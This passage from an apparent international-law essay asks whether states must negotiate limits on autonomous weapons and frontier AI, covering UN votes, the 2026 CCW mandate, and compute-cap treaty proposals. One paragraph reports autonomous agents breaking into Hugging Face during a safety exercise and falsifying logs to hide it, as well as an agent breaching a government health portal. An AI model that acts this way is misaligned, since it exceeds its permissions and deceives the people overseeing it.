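The record on outer space is much worse. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons from orbit but contains no promise to negotiate further limits. The General Assembly has called for talks on preventing an arms race in space since the early 1980s. The Conference on Disarmament had a committee on the subject from 1985 to 1994, but never gave it a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia and China proposed a treaty in 2008, which the United States rejected, partly because the draft included no way to verify compliance.

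In December 2025 the Assembly was still inviting the Conference to set up a working group, according to the United Nations. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament meetings, gives the vote as 177 to 2 with 1 abstention. Decades of nearly unanimous votes have not led to a treaty, or to a court case over the refusal to negotiate one. The lack of a court case suggests that governments treat these resolutions as political appeals.

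### The expert group on autonomous weapons

States are now discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which critics call "killer robots". The draft *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) provisionally defines them as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. This definition excludes a remotely piloted drone if a person chooses each target.

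The draft came from a Group of Governmental Experts that the CCW parties established in 2016, after several years of informal meetings. The parties renewed the group's mandate in 2023. Under the renewed mandate, as quoted in the CCW's *Final report* (2025), the group was to continue its discussions and "formulate" the "elements" of an "instrument" by consensus, without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be. It could also formulate "other possible measures".

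The wording of this mandate is mostly noncommittal. "Formulate" is weaker than "negotiate", "elements" are less than a full text, and an "instrument" could be a treaty or voluntary guidelines. The group was to meet for ten days a year and finish "preferably before the end of 2025". It adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to an automatic transcript by UN Transcripts.

The group also had to work and adopt its report by consensus, so any one state could block the result by formally objecting. The draft of December 2025 stated that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a state could accept a paragraph in March and reopen it in September.

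This veto gives a state more power than it needs to protect its own freedom. Each CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a government that dislikes a ban on autonomous weapons could let others adopt one and stay out. If it objects, the others cannot make a treaty in that forum. It may object because a treaty can bind its allies, make a weapon disreputable and eventually contribute to customary law.

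States that want a treaty can leave the forum and negotiate one elsewhere. Frustration with the delay over landmines led states to do this, and the result was the Ottawa Convention of 1997, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Another group of states banned cluster munitions in the same way in 2008. But major military powers may not join such treaties. The United States never ratified the Ottawa Convention, although it reduced its landmine stockpile over time.

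### Four years of resolutions

The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, took up autonomous weapons in 2023. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on draft resolutions in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes in December.

Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the resolution in the first committee vote. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained, according to the United Nations. The resolution stressed an "urgent need" to address the challenges these weapons raise, but asked only for governments' views and a report.

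*161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, covers the 2024 committee vote. The resolution set up talks in New York that for the first time included all states and not just the parties to the CCW. A short post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, compares the Assembly's votes in 2023 and 2024. It notes that five small states added their votes after the committee stage in 2024, so modest changes in the totals may reflect attendance more than opinion.

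The coalition's *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports the next committee vote and quotes the draft's concern about "the risk of an emerging arms race". The catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records the Assembly's vote on 1 December. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which in October 2026 described the latest text as a call by 163 states to negotiate.

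| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152 in favour | Governments' views and a report |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166 in favour | Talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Completion of the expert group's elements "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | Vote still to come in late November | Negotiation of an instrument |

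Support has been stable while the requests have become stronger, so the series is better evidence than four identical resolutions would be. Support for negotiating also grew during the expert group's March 2026 session. WILPF, the women's peace organisation that runs Reaching Critical Will, counted over 40 states in favour of negotiating on the basis of the draft at the start and over 70 by the end.

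States agree less on related subjects. In 2025 a resolution on AI in the military domain passed the First Committee by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but voted against this one, calling it a step down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. A new resolution on the risks of AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Six of the eight opponents have nuclear weapons: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

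### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW parties began their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Three years earlier, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had jointly called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. The conference could no longer produce a treaty by then, but it could decide to open negotiations.

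*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the week. Løvold works for Lex International, which supports a treaty, and parts of his account rest on what delegates said in the corridors. He reports that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states preferred a deadline of one year. According to WGCU, the United States wanted five years to draft non-binding guidelines.

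The proposal then became weaker in stages:

- By Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
- On Friday delegates discussed a "framework protocol", then a protocol, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
- At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
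- By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The president of the conference confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

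The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. The expert group may recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both assessments are reasonable, because the parties have agreed for the first time to produce an instrument but have not agreed that it will be binding.

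### A legal duty or a work programme?

The 2026 mandate looks much more like a work programme than a legal duty. Under the test the Court applied to Bolivia's claim, the words and circumstances must show an intention to be bound. The parties gave a conference body a task and a timetable, but the mandate contains no undertaking by each state. They also considered the word "negotiate" and removed it because at least one government would not accept it. A court could hardly infer from this history that that government had bound itself to negotiate.

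In a 1988 judgment on a case between Nicaragua and Honduras, the Court held that good faith is not in itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist. The convention also contains no promise to negotiate new protocols that the mandate could be said to apply. One could still argue that, since no state objected to the final text, each one agreed that the group should elaborate an instrument, and it would be inconsistent for any of them to sabotage the work. That argument has some force, though more as a matter of diplomacy than of law.

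Suppose Arden and Brevia are both parties to the CCW, and Arden sends nobody to the expert group in 2027 and 2028. If a treaty obliged Arden to negotiate on autonomous weapons, its absence would almost certainly be a breach. Under the group's mandate alone, Arden's absence is unhelpful, but Brevia would struggle to name a legal obligation that Arden has broken.

The same difficulty affects a complaint made by diplomats at the conference. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage, says they accused Russia of deliberately obstructing the talks and not acting in good faith, unlike the Americans, who had looked for a compromise. Even if the accusation is fair, it would matter legally only if Russia already owed a duty to negotiate.

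The parties can still negotiate in practice despite the change of verb. Delegates who exchange drafts and make concessions for two years are negotiating, whatever they call it. But as with the talks between Bolivia and Chile after 1975, that would not prove that they had a legal duty to negotiate.

### Do the votes show a belief that talks are required?

General Assembly resolutions can be evidence of *opinio juris*. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court said that whether a resolution counts as evidence depends on its content and the conditions of its adoption, and that a series of resolutions may show a rule gradually forming. It found that the resolutions declaring the use of nuclear weapons illegal were not enough to establish *opinio juris*, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained.

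The resolutions on autonomous weapons have far fewer opponents, so they are weak mainly in their content. In 2025 the UN General Assembly asked the CCW parties to work towards completing the elements, with negotiations to follow in future. It used the phrase "calls upon", which is how states usually request something they want. By contrast, the resolutions that follow up the 1996 opinion underline an existing obligation to negotiate. If states believed they already had to negotiate on autonomous weapons, the sponsors would have had good reason to say so.

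It also matters which states are opposed, because under the North Sea judgment the practice behind a customary rule must include that of the states it specially affects. For autonomous weapons, these presumably include the states developing them, such as Russia, Israel and the United States. WGCU reported before the conference that all three were expected to oppose binding rules. The United States also changed its vote on military AI between 2024 and 2025, which looks like a change of policy, since the law had not obviously changed in a year.

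Press reports conflict on some governments' positions. WGCU lists France and Germany among at least 50 states that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, while Antena 3 lists them among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. The two governments' written statements would be better evidence.

### The duty to review new weapons

States do have one general duty that covers all new weapons. It comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions on the law of war. A party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether using it would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances" by the protocol or any other international law that applies to that party.

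Suppose Arden develops a drone that selects its own targets. Its lawyers must ask, for example, whether the drone can distinguish soldiers from civilians and recognise a soldier who is surrendering. They may conclude that using it is lawful against warships on the open sea but not in a city. Arden must then restrict the drone's use or change its design. On a sensible reading, Article 36 requires another review if an update substantially changes the drone's software.

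Article 36 requires Arden to review its own drone, but not to negotiate with Brevia, consult it, publish the result or even announce that the drone exists. The review applies existing law, so if the drone passes, Article 36 does not limit how many Arden may build. The United States, India and Israel have not joined the protocol, although the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. It is disputed whether customary law requires such reviews.

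The drafting history of Article 36 weakens the case for a general duty to negotiate. At the conference that produced the protocol, some states proposed a standing committee to consider restrictions on particular weapons, but the proposal did not get the required two-thirds majority. The conference instead recommended a separate meeting on conventional weapons, which led to the CCW. States therefore made each government responsible for judging all its own new weapons under Article 36, and dealt with joint limits separately.

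### Two ways to read the practice

Supporters of a general duty to negotiate can point to how often states have started talks, including on nuclear, chemical and seabed weapons, blinding lasers and now autonomous weapons, sometimes before anyone had deployed the weapon. A duty in a treaty is also not necessarily new, because states often write down what custom already requires. On this reading, Article VI, Article IX and Article V are examples of a wider rule, and the votes since 2023 are its latest confirmation.

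The other reading is that states wrote these clauses because no such rule existed. Each promise covers one subject, and governments bargained over its wording. If states already had to negotiate about every new weapon, supporters of a chemical ban would have gained little from Article IX, and Russia would have had little reason to keep "negotiate" out of the 2026 mandate.

The Court faced a similar choice in *Diallo*, a 2007 case between Guinea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Guinea argued that custom had changed, citing the many treaties that give foreign investors special protection. The Court answered that such treaties were not enough to show a change and "could equally show the contrary". A long list of promises to negotiate is ambiguous in the same way, so the decisive evidence has to be what states say about why they negotiate.

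That evidence favours the second reading. States have usually presented talks on new weapons as a choice or as something a specific treaty requires, and the main military powers have resisted wording that would commit them further. Practice may still support something weaker, such as an emerging expectation that states will at least discuss a weapon that alarms most of the world. Even Russia took part in the Geneva conference and accepted two more years of work. This expectation could become a duty to negotiate only if states, including those building the weapons, said that the law requires the talks.

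## Whether the reasoning reaches frontier AI

Someone who thinks that rival states must negotiate limits on frontier AI, even without a treaty that requires it, could assemble an argument from the Court's cases:

1. States are in an arms race over frontier AI.
2. International law obliges them to negotiate limits on it.
3. The subject is definite enough to negotiate about.
4. They must therefore negotiate now, whether or not they are in a legal dispute.

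This argument is a reconstruction, and no court has ruled on it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the Hong Kong law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, comes fairly close to it, but argues that states must regulate AI, which is a different duty from negotiating limits. Most of the difficulty lies in the second premise.

### Is there an arms race?

The United States and China are clearly rivals in AI, and each responds to the other. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Four days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies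 rent in data centres abroad. Bessent added that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy while it tried to develop its own.

It is harder to show that the two states are competing for a *military* capability. The best evidence concerns cyberattacks. In September 2026 the American company OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its own risk scale, which none of its earlier models had reached. OpenAI also restricted access to the model's full cyber abilities, so the rating was probably more than publicity. Armed forces would value a model that can break into well-defended systems.

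But the same model also has many civilian uses. Nobody counts a country's airliners as armaments just because its large aircraft industry could build bombers. The comparison is imperfect because a factory needs time to switch to bombers, whereas a general-purpose model can switch from repairing a network to attacking one as soon as someone gives it new instructions. Even so, a company's rating measures what a model could do, not whether a state has adopted it as a weapon.

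The first premise is therefore partly true. States are competing over military uses of AI, and frontier models contribute to those uses, but much of the competition is commercial. Whether there is an arms race has limited legal importance. States are free to arm, so a race does not create a duty to negotiate, and a treaty can require talks before any race begins, as the Seabed Treaty does.

### When a state answers for a company

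Private companies build most of the leading American models. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as its army, and of bodies it empowers to exercise governmental authority. It is responsible for other private conduct mainly if it instructed, directed or controlled that conduct, or later adopted it as its own.

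The Court has applied the test of control strictly. In 1986 it held that American support for the contras did not make the United States responsible for their abuses, because responsibility required effective control of the operations in which the contras committed those abuses.

By that standard, the United States is not responsible for every model that OpenAI trains. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that President Trump had asked American AI companies not to slow down, so that the country could stay ahead of China. A company can ignore such a request. The United States would probably be responsible if the Pentagon ordered a model designed to disable foreign power grids and supervised the work. The same test applies to Chinese companies, and state ownership alone does not meet it.

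A state can have a duty to negotiate about conduct it is not responsible for. The United Kingdom and Iceland had to negotiate over fishing by private vessels, and the duty to prevent harm covers private factories. If the United States had a duty to negotiate with China over frontier AI, it could not refuse on the ground that companies train the models.

### Looking for the duty in existing texts

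#### Article VI of the NPT

The United States and China are parties to the NPT, so both must pursue negotiations on a treaty on general and complete disarmament. Such a treaty would presumably cover AI that a state builds as a weapon.

This does not amount to a duty to negotiate limits on frontier AI. A general-purpose model is not obviously a weapon, and Article VI calls for one treaty on disarmament in general, not separate talks on each technology. If it did require separate talks, the later promises on seabed and chemical weapons would have added little.

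The part of Article VI on the nuclear arms race is more useful. Suppose Arden trains a model that can track Brevia's nuclear-armed submarines, and Brevia builds more warheads because it fears losing the submarines. The model is helping to drive a nuclear arms race, so a limit on using AI to track submarines could be one of the "effective measures" that Article VI mentions. The two states would not have to choose that measure, but Arden could hardly claim it was outside the subject. Such talks would cover one use of the model, not how large a model Arden may train.

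#### Resolutions, summits and the Council of Europe

The UN General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI by consensus in March 2024, and a second resolution in August 2025 created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. Both cover only non-military AI. The consensus is evidence that states want to discuss civilian AI, but not that they believe the law obliges them to limit it. The United States voted against the Assembly's 2025 resolution on military AI.

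At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to sustain a global dialogue. The language is political, but it may matter for due diligence, which depends partly on what a state knows. A government that endorsed the declaration can hardly claim later that nobody had warned it. Druzin and colleagues quote China's representative at the summit, who called AI technologies "uncertain, unexplainable". Political support has since weakened, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025.

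The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty adopted in 2024, excludes national defence and lets parties leave out activities that protect their national security (Article 3). The closest it comes to a limit is Article 16, which requires each party to assess for itself whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. China did not take part in drafting the convention.

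#### The US–China dialogue

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China confirmed that the two countries would hold formal talks on AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The two countries defined these talks more clearly at a summit in Washington in September. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports almost the same terms, but uses "artificial intelligence" instead of "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers and the White House used.

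These words are somewhat stronger than the expressions of willingness in Bolivia's case, because the two governments agreed to do specific things. A court could perhaps find that they owe each other an incident channel. But even if the whole text were binding, it would require only an exchange of views and a channel, not a negotiation on limits.

Trump's statements also count against an intention to negotiate limits. Mint reports that before the summit he said super intelligence would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. His claim is poor evidence of what China thought, and Xi Jinping did call for AI to stay under human control. But an agreement creates a duty to negotiate only if both states accepted that duty.

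The plans for the next round were similar. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists Bessent's aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up direct alerts about serious incidents. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two states to discuss comprehensive governance. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explained that even for the alerts, each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and then both must agree on how serious an incident has to be before one warns the other.

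Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent said on television that the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This resembles arms limitation more closely, because it would restrict how armed forces use AI, but the public evidence for it is thin. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported Xi's remarks in more general terms, as a call to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

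States can bind themselves orally, but a court would first need to know what the two presidents said. Bessent said they accepted a rule about using AI, but he did not mention any promise to negotiate further rules.

### Two sentences in a communiqué

The wording that would create a duty is not hard to write. Suppose the presidents of Arden and Brevia end a summit by signing a joint communiqué, and their officials have prepared two versions of the sentence on AI:

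- "The two sides will continue dialogue on advanced AI."
- "The two sides undertake to negotiate in good faith a limit on the computing power used to train AI models."

Under the test in Bolivia's case, a court would look at the words, the subject and the circumstances to decide whether the presidents intended to be legally bound.

| | "Will continue dialogue" | "Undertake to negotiate in good faith" |
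|---|---|---|
| Verb | Describes a plan; common in political texts | Accepts a commitment; used in Article VI of the NPT |
| Subject | AI in general, with no stated aim | A limit on something the two sides can measure |
| What would count as a breach | Hard to say, since one more meeting might be enough | Refusing to meet, or rejecting every possible limit |
| Likely result | No duty to negotiate | A duty to negotiate, unless the context points the other way |

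The first sentence is very close to the wording of the Charaña declaration, in which the Court found no duty.

The second sentence would probably create a duty even though it appears in a communiqué. In *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* (1978), a case between Greece and Turkey, the Court accepted that a joint communiqué can be an international agreement, depending on its terms and context. It held that the communiqué in that case did not commit Turkey to what Greece claimed.

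Context could therefore make the second sentence non-binding too. If the communiqué opens by stating that it records political intentions only, Arden owes Brevia nothing under it. The result might be the same if Arden's foreign minister says at the signing that the text creates no obligations and Brevia's minister does not object, as happened with the Bolivian and Chilean minutes of 1920. But if both governments register the communiqué with the UN as a treaty, neither could easily deny that they meant to be bound.

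The terms that the United States and China announced in September 2026 are much closer to the first sentence. If the two states agreed to the second sentence at a later summit, the second premise would immediately become true for them, at least for computing power.

### Harm across borders

Without such a promise, the best remaining candidates are the duties to prevent harm and to cooperate. In one respect, they fit AI better than missiles, because one of the main fears about frontier AI is that a system will accidentally do damage that no government wanted.

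Small accidents of this kind have already happened. VOA reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Nothing in these reports suggests that the US government intended to attack Australia. But if the company's work creates a risk of significant harm in Australia, the United States must exercise due diligence over it, even though the company is private. Under the 2001 articles on prevention, Australia could ask for an explanation and, if not satisfied, for consultations.

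The articles cover harm that arises from "physical consequences", so a theft of data may not qualify. A failure of hospital systems that kills patients is a stronger case. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, expects the US–China channel to focus on incidents of roughly that seriousness. It is also unsettled how far the duty to prevent applies to computer networks. UN expert reports state that governments should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations, but they present this as a voluntary norm.

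Even if Australia overcame both doubts, it would be entitled to talks about safeguards on a particular activity. It could demand a limit on model size only if it showed that lesser measures would not control the risk.

The duty to cooperate could go further. If a sufficiently capable system might escape control, Arden cannot remove the danger by stopping its own laboratory while Brevia's continues. The Court reasoned similarly in its 2025 climate opinion, but there it could rely on decades of treaties and on scientific reports that states broadly accepted. For AI it would have some summit declarations and a scientific panel that the General Assembly created only in 2025.

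States may also choose how they cooperate. An incident channel and shared testing methods might be enough for now, particularly while scientists disagree about the danger. The US–China dialogue is therefore weak evidence of a duty to negotiate limits, but the two states could cite it to show that they are already cooperating.

### A duty to regulate

Druzin and colleagues argue that if AI might cause human extinction, international law requires every state to regulate it, even if nobody can say how likely extinction is. They base this duty on the precautionary principle and the right to life.

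#### From precaution to action

They begin with the dispute among scientists over whether AI threatens humanity at all, which makes the threat harder to deal with than one that is known to exist but has an uncertain probability. Still, they cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They think this level of alarm is enough to justify precaution, and that waiting for proof could leave no time to respond.

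The precautionary principle developed in environmental law, so those who argue that it covers AI have to explain why. They point out that the 1972 Stockholm and 1992 Rio declarations aimed to protect people as well as nature, and that treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety have since carried the principle into public health. They conclude that it is a general principle of international law that extends to dangerous technologies.

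Precaution can demand more or less of a state:

- On the strongest reading, a state may not allow a risky product on the market until its developer has shown that it is safe. Druzin and colleagues find this logical for AI, because developers should understand the dangers before they sell their products, but concede that it lacks enough international support.
- On a middle reading, precaution is part of due diligence, so a state must act on plausible signs of serious risk.
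- On the weakest reading, precaution only permits action. It could help a state defend its AI rules against a claim that they break trade law.

The article also derives a duty to cooperate from precaution. In the *MOX Plant* case of 2001, Ireland objected to a British nuclear fuel plant, and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that "prudence and caution" required the two states to exchange information about the risks and devise ways to deal with them. This is the closest the article comes to a duty to negotiate.

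#### From the right to life to regulation

Human rights treaties forbid states to take life arbitrarily. That prohibition does not directly bind companies, as the article acknowledges, but states must also protect people's lives from other dangers. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, interprets this duty to cover "reasonably foreseeable threats", even those that kill nobody.

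The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty in cases about a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes. The court requires states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. Druzin and colleagues infer that a state must assess the risks of AI and pass laws to control them, whether a ministry or a private company runs the laboratory. They deliberately leave open what form the regulation should take.

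#### Objections

Some critics of AI regulation weigh its costs against its benefits. John McGinnis, an American law professor, argues that the benefits of AI are certain while the danger of extinction is speculative, so regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues reply by citing Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of precaution who accepts it for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. The reply is effective against critics who rely on Sunstein, but it shows only that regulation would be sensible, not that the law requires it.

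The legal objections are more serious, and the article's footnotes contain several. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no authoritative decision of an international court had recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. Arie Trouwborst, a specialist on the subject, restricts the principle to the environment. In the pulp mills case, the International Court of Justice declined to let precaution reverse the burden of proof. The middle reading is compatible with the Court's 2025 climate opinion, but it requires another duty for precaution to attach to.

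The right to life could provide that duty, although the cases are less helpful than they first appear. Those about a waste site and a reservoir involved familiar dangers, whereas scientists dispute whether AI could cause extinction. The article also relies on *Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Human Rights Committee considered a threat that rising seas would pose in ten to fifteen years. The Committee did not find that Australia had violated the right to life, partly because there was still time to protect the islanders.

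A further problem is that China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. Druzin and colleagues answer that the right to life is also customary law. This is correct for the basic right, but the detailed duties to license and supervise come mainly from the European Court and the Committee, and it is much less clear that those duties are customary.

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not establish a duty to negotiate, because a state can regulate alone. Arden could license its laboratories, inspect them and punish violations without speaking to Brevia. The argument would also have to show that Arden must seek an agreement with Brevia because regulating at home cannot protect its people if a Brevian laboratory could cause the same disaster. That step is reasonable, and the passage on *MOX Plant* gives it some support. But in that case two neighbours had to discuss one identified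 plant, and worldwide limits on a technology are a much broader matter.

### What would the states negotiate about?

The third premise is easier to defend, because a duty to negotiate does not need a precise object. Article VI of the NPT refers only to "effective measures". Negotiations on frontier AI would have at least three plausible objects.

| | What the states would agree | How inspectors could check it | Main weakness |
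|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | A maximum amount of computing power for training a model | Count chips and examine how data centres use them | Better methods achieve more with the same computing power |
| Capability threshold | A ban or special rules for models with certain abilities | Run agreed tests on each model | Tests can miss abilities, and usually come after training |
| Pause | No larger training runs until a set date or event | Look for large training runs | The states still have to agree on what happens afterwards |

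*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) shows how specific a compute cap can be. The draft treaty bans AI systems trained with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and requires states to regulate those trained with between 10^21 and 10^24. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable values) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 1.7 trillion tokens would therefore be at the limit, since 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^12 is about 10^24.

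The draft bans developing, possessing or using a system above the cap. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at roughly twenty times the cap. States would therefore have to give up models that they and their companies already use, which is closer to disarmament than to arms limitation.

Exact figures can also leave loopholes. Miotti defines the operations as 32-bit, a measure of how precisely a computer stores each number, but developers now do most large-scale training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. A state that read the text literally could claim that most of its training did not count.

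The cap would also go out of date. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, after four years a training run at the cap could produce a model that would originally have needed sixteen times as much computing power. The draft therefore requires the parties to review the cap at least once a year, so they would have to keep negotiating for as long as the treaty lasted.

A capability threshold avoids that problem because it targets what a model can do, but it depends on definitions and tests that the parties may dispute. Miotti also includes one, a ban on "human-level" AI, which he defines by performance across "a wide variety of intellectual tasks". Arden and Brevia could argue for years about whether a model meets that description. A narrower threshold, such as the ability to break into well-defended systems without human help, would be easier to test.

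Although a pause looks like the simplest option, it keeps the leading state ahead and gives that state a reason to prolong it. The states also need to agree on when the pause ends. Under Miotti's proposal, an international agency may lift the cap once it has compelling evidence that it can build and deploy human-level AI safely. If the aim is safety, such a condition is better than a fixed date, but a rival may fear that it will never be met.

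#### The verification problem

Druzin and colleagues write that governments can monitor the production of nuclear weapons, whereas AI is code that anyone with enough computing power can run. This fairly describes a finished model, which people can copy, but training a new frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips in data centres that use a great deal of electricity.

A stricter cap on training compute is harder for inspectors to verify, because a state needs fewer chips to exceed it. A modern AI chip might perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. At that rate, a thousand chips would reach 10^24 operations in 29 days, and a state could probably hide that many. Reaching 10^26 operations in the same time would take 100,000 chips, which would be much harder to conceal.

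Counting chips is not enough, because the same chips can train a new model or serve the users of an old one. Inspectors would also need a way to learn what the chips are computing, which could expose commercial and military secrets. Miotti's proposal would require states to report where their large concentrations of chips are, but leaves states to negotiate the rules for independent inspectors later, in good faith. A 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would go further by requiring advanced chips to be gathered in monitored facilities and restricting research that makes training more efficient.

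Verification problems do not make frontier AI too vague a subject for a duty to negotiate, but they would affect how a court judged the talks. Arden could properly reject a cap because it had no way to check Brevia's compliance. Its position under the North Sea test would be much weaker if it also rejected every inspection proposal on grounds of secrecy.

### How a treaty could supply the missing duty

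Under Article IX of Miotti's draft, each party "undertakes to pursue in good faith negotiations" on effective measures to end an AI arms race and prevent any future one. This commitment would supply what the second premise lacks. Its wording closely follows Article VI of the NPT.

Unlike Article VI, Article IX mentions preventing a race, so states could not avoid talks by denying that a race had begun. It also does not mention disarmament, the "precise result" in the 1996 opinion, so a court would probably require only an honest effort to agree. The draft defines artificial intelligence in six different ways but does not define an "arms race".

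States could accept this article without the rest of the draft. The United States and China could sign a treaty containing only a promise to negotiate and a date for the first meeting. The history of Article VI suggests that rivals may accept such a promise even if they reject specific limits, but that the promise may not produce those limits for decades.

The treaty would bind only the states that joined it. If they disagreed about its meaning, Article XII of the draft would require them to consult and seek a settlement by peaceful means of their choice, but it would not refer the dispute to the Court.

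### Must they negotiate now?

The fourth premise is right that a state can owe a duty to negotiate before any legal dispute exists. But it depends on the second premise, and no existing source supports a duty to negotiate limits on frontier AI as a whole. Narrower duties to talk may still apply, depending on what one state asks of another.

Suppose Brevia writes to Arden three times about AI:

- In the first letter, Brevia proposes a cap on training compute. If Arden does not reply and the two have no relevant treaty, Arden has been unhelpful but has probably not broken the law. If a promise like Article IX were in force between them, Arden would probably be in breach once a reasonable time had passed.
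- In the second letter, Brevia asks to discuss AI systems that track nuclear submarines. If both states are parties to the NPT, Arden need not accept this as a separate negotiation. But its silence would be evidence against it if it was also refusing other talks on the nuclear arms race.
- In the third letter, Brevia reports that an agent from an Arden laboratory has shut down two Brevian hospitals, explains why it expects more failures, and asks for consultations. Here Arden has the weakest excuse for silence, because the duty to prevent harm probably requires it to investigate and respond, even though Brevia has not yet accused it of breaking the law.

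## How a claim about AI could come before the Court

Brevia's letter about the hospitals may oblige Arden to respond, but it does not bring Arden before a court. Even if states have a duty to negotiate limits on frontier AI, a state could bring a claim for breach to the International Court of Justice only if the state it accused had consented to the Court's jurisdiction. The two leading AI powers have given no general consent. A UN body could request an advisory opinion without any state's consent, but the opinion would not be binding.

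### Which AI states accept the Court's jurisdiction

In February 2026 Iceland became the 75th state with a declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction in advance (Karsu, 2026, *Iceland Recognizes ICJ’s Compulsory Jurisdiction*). Information on the positions of the main AI states comes mostly from the United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*.

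| State | General acceptance? | Points that matter for a claim about AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Ended its acceptance in 1985 |
| China | No | In 1972 disowned a declaration made by the previous Chinese government |
| France | No | Ended its acceptance in 1974 |
| Israel | No | Ended its acceptance in 1985 |
| Russia, South Korea, United Arab Emirates | No | No declaration on the UN list |
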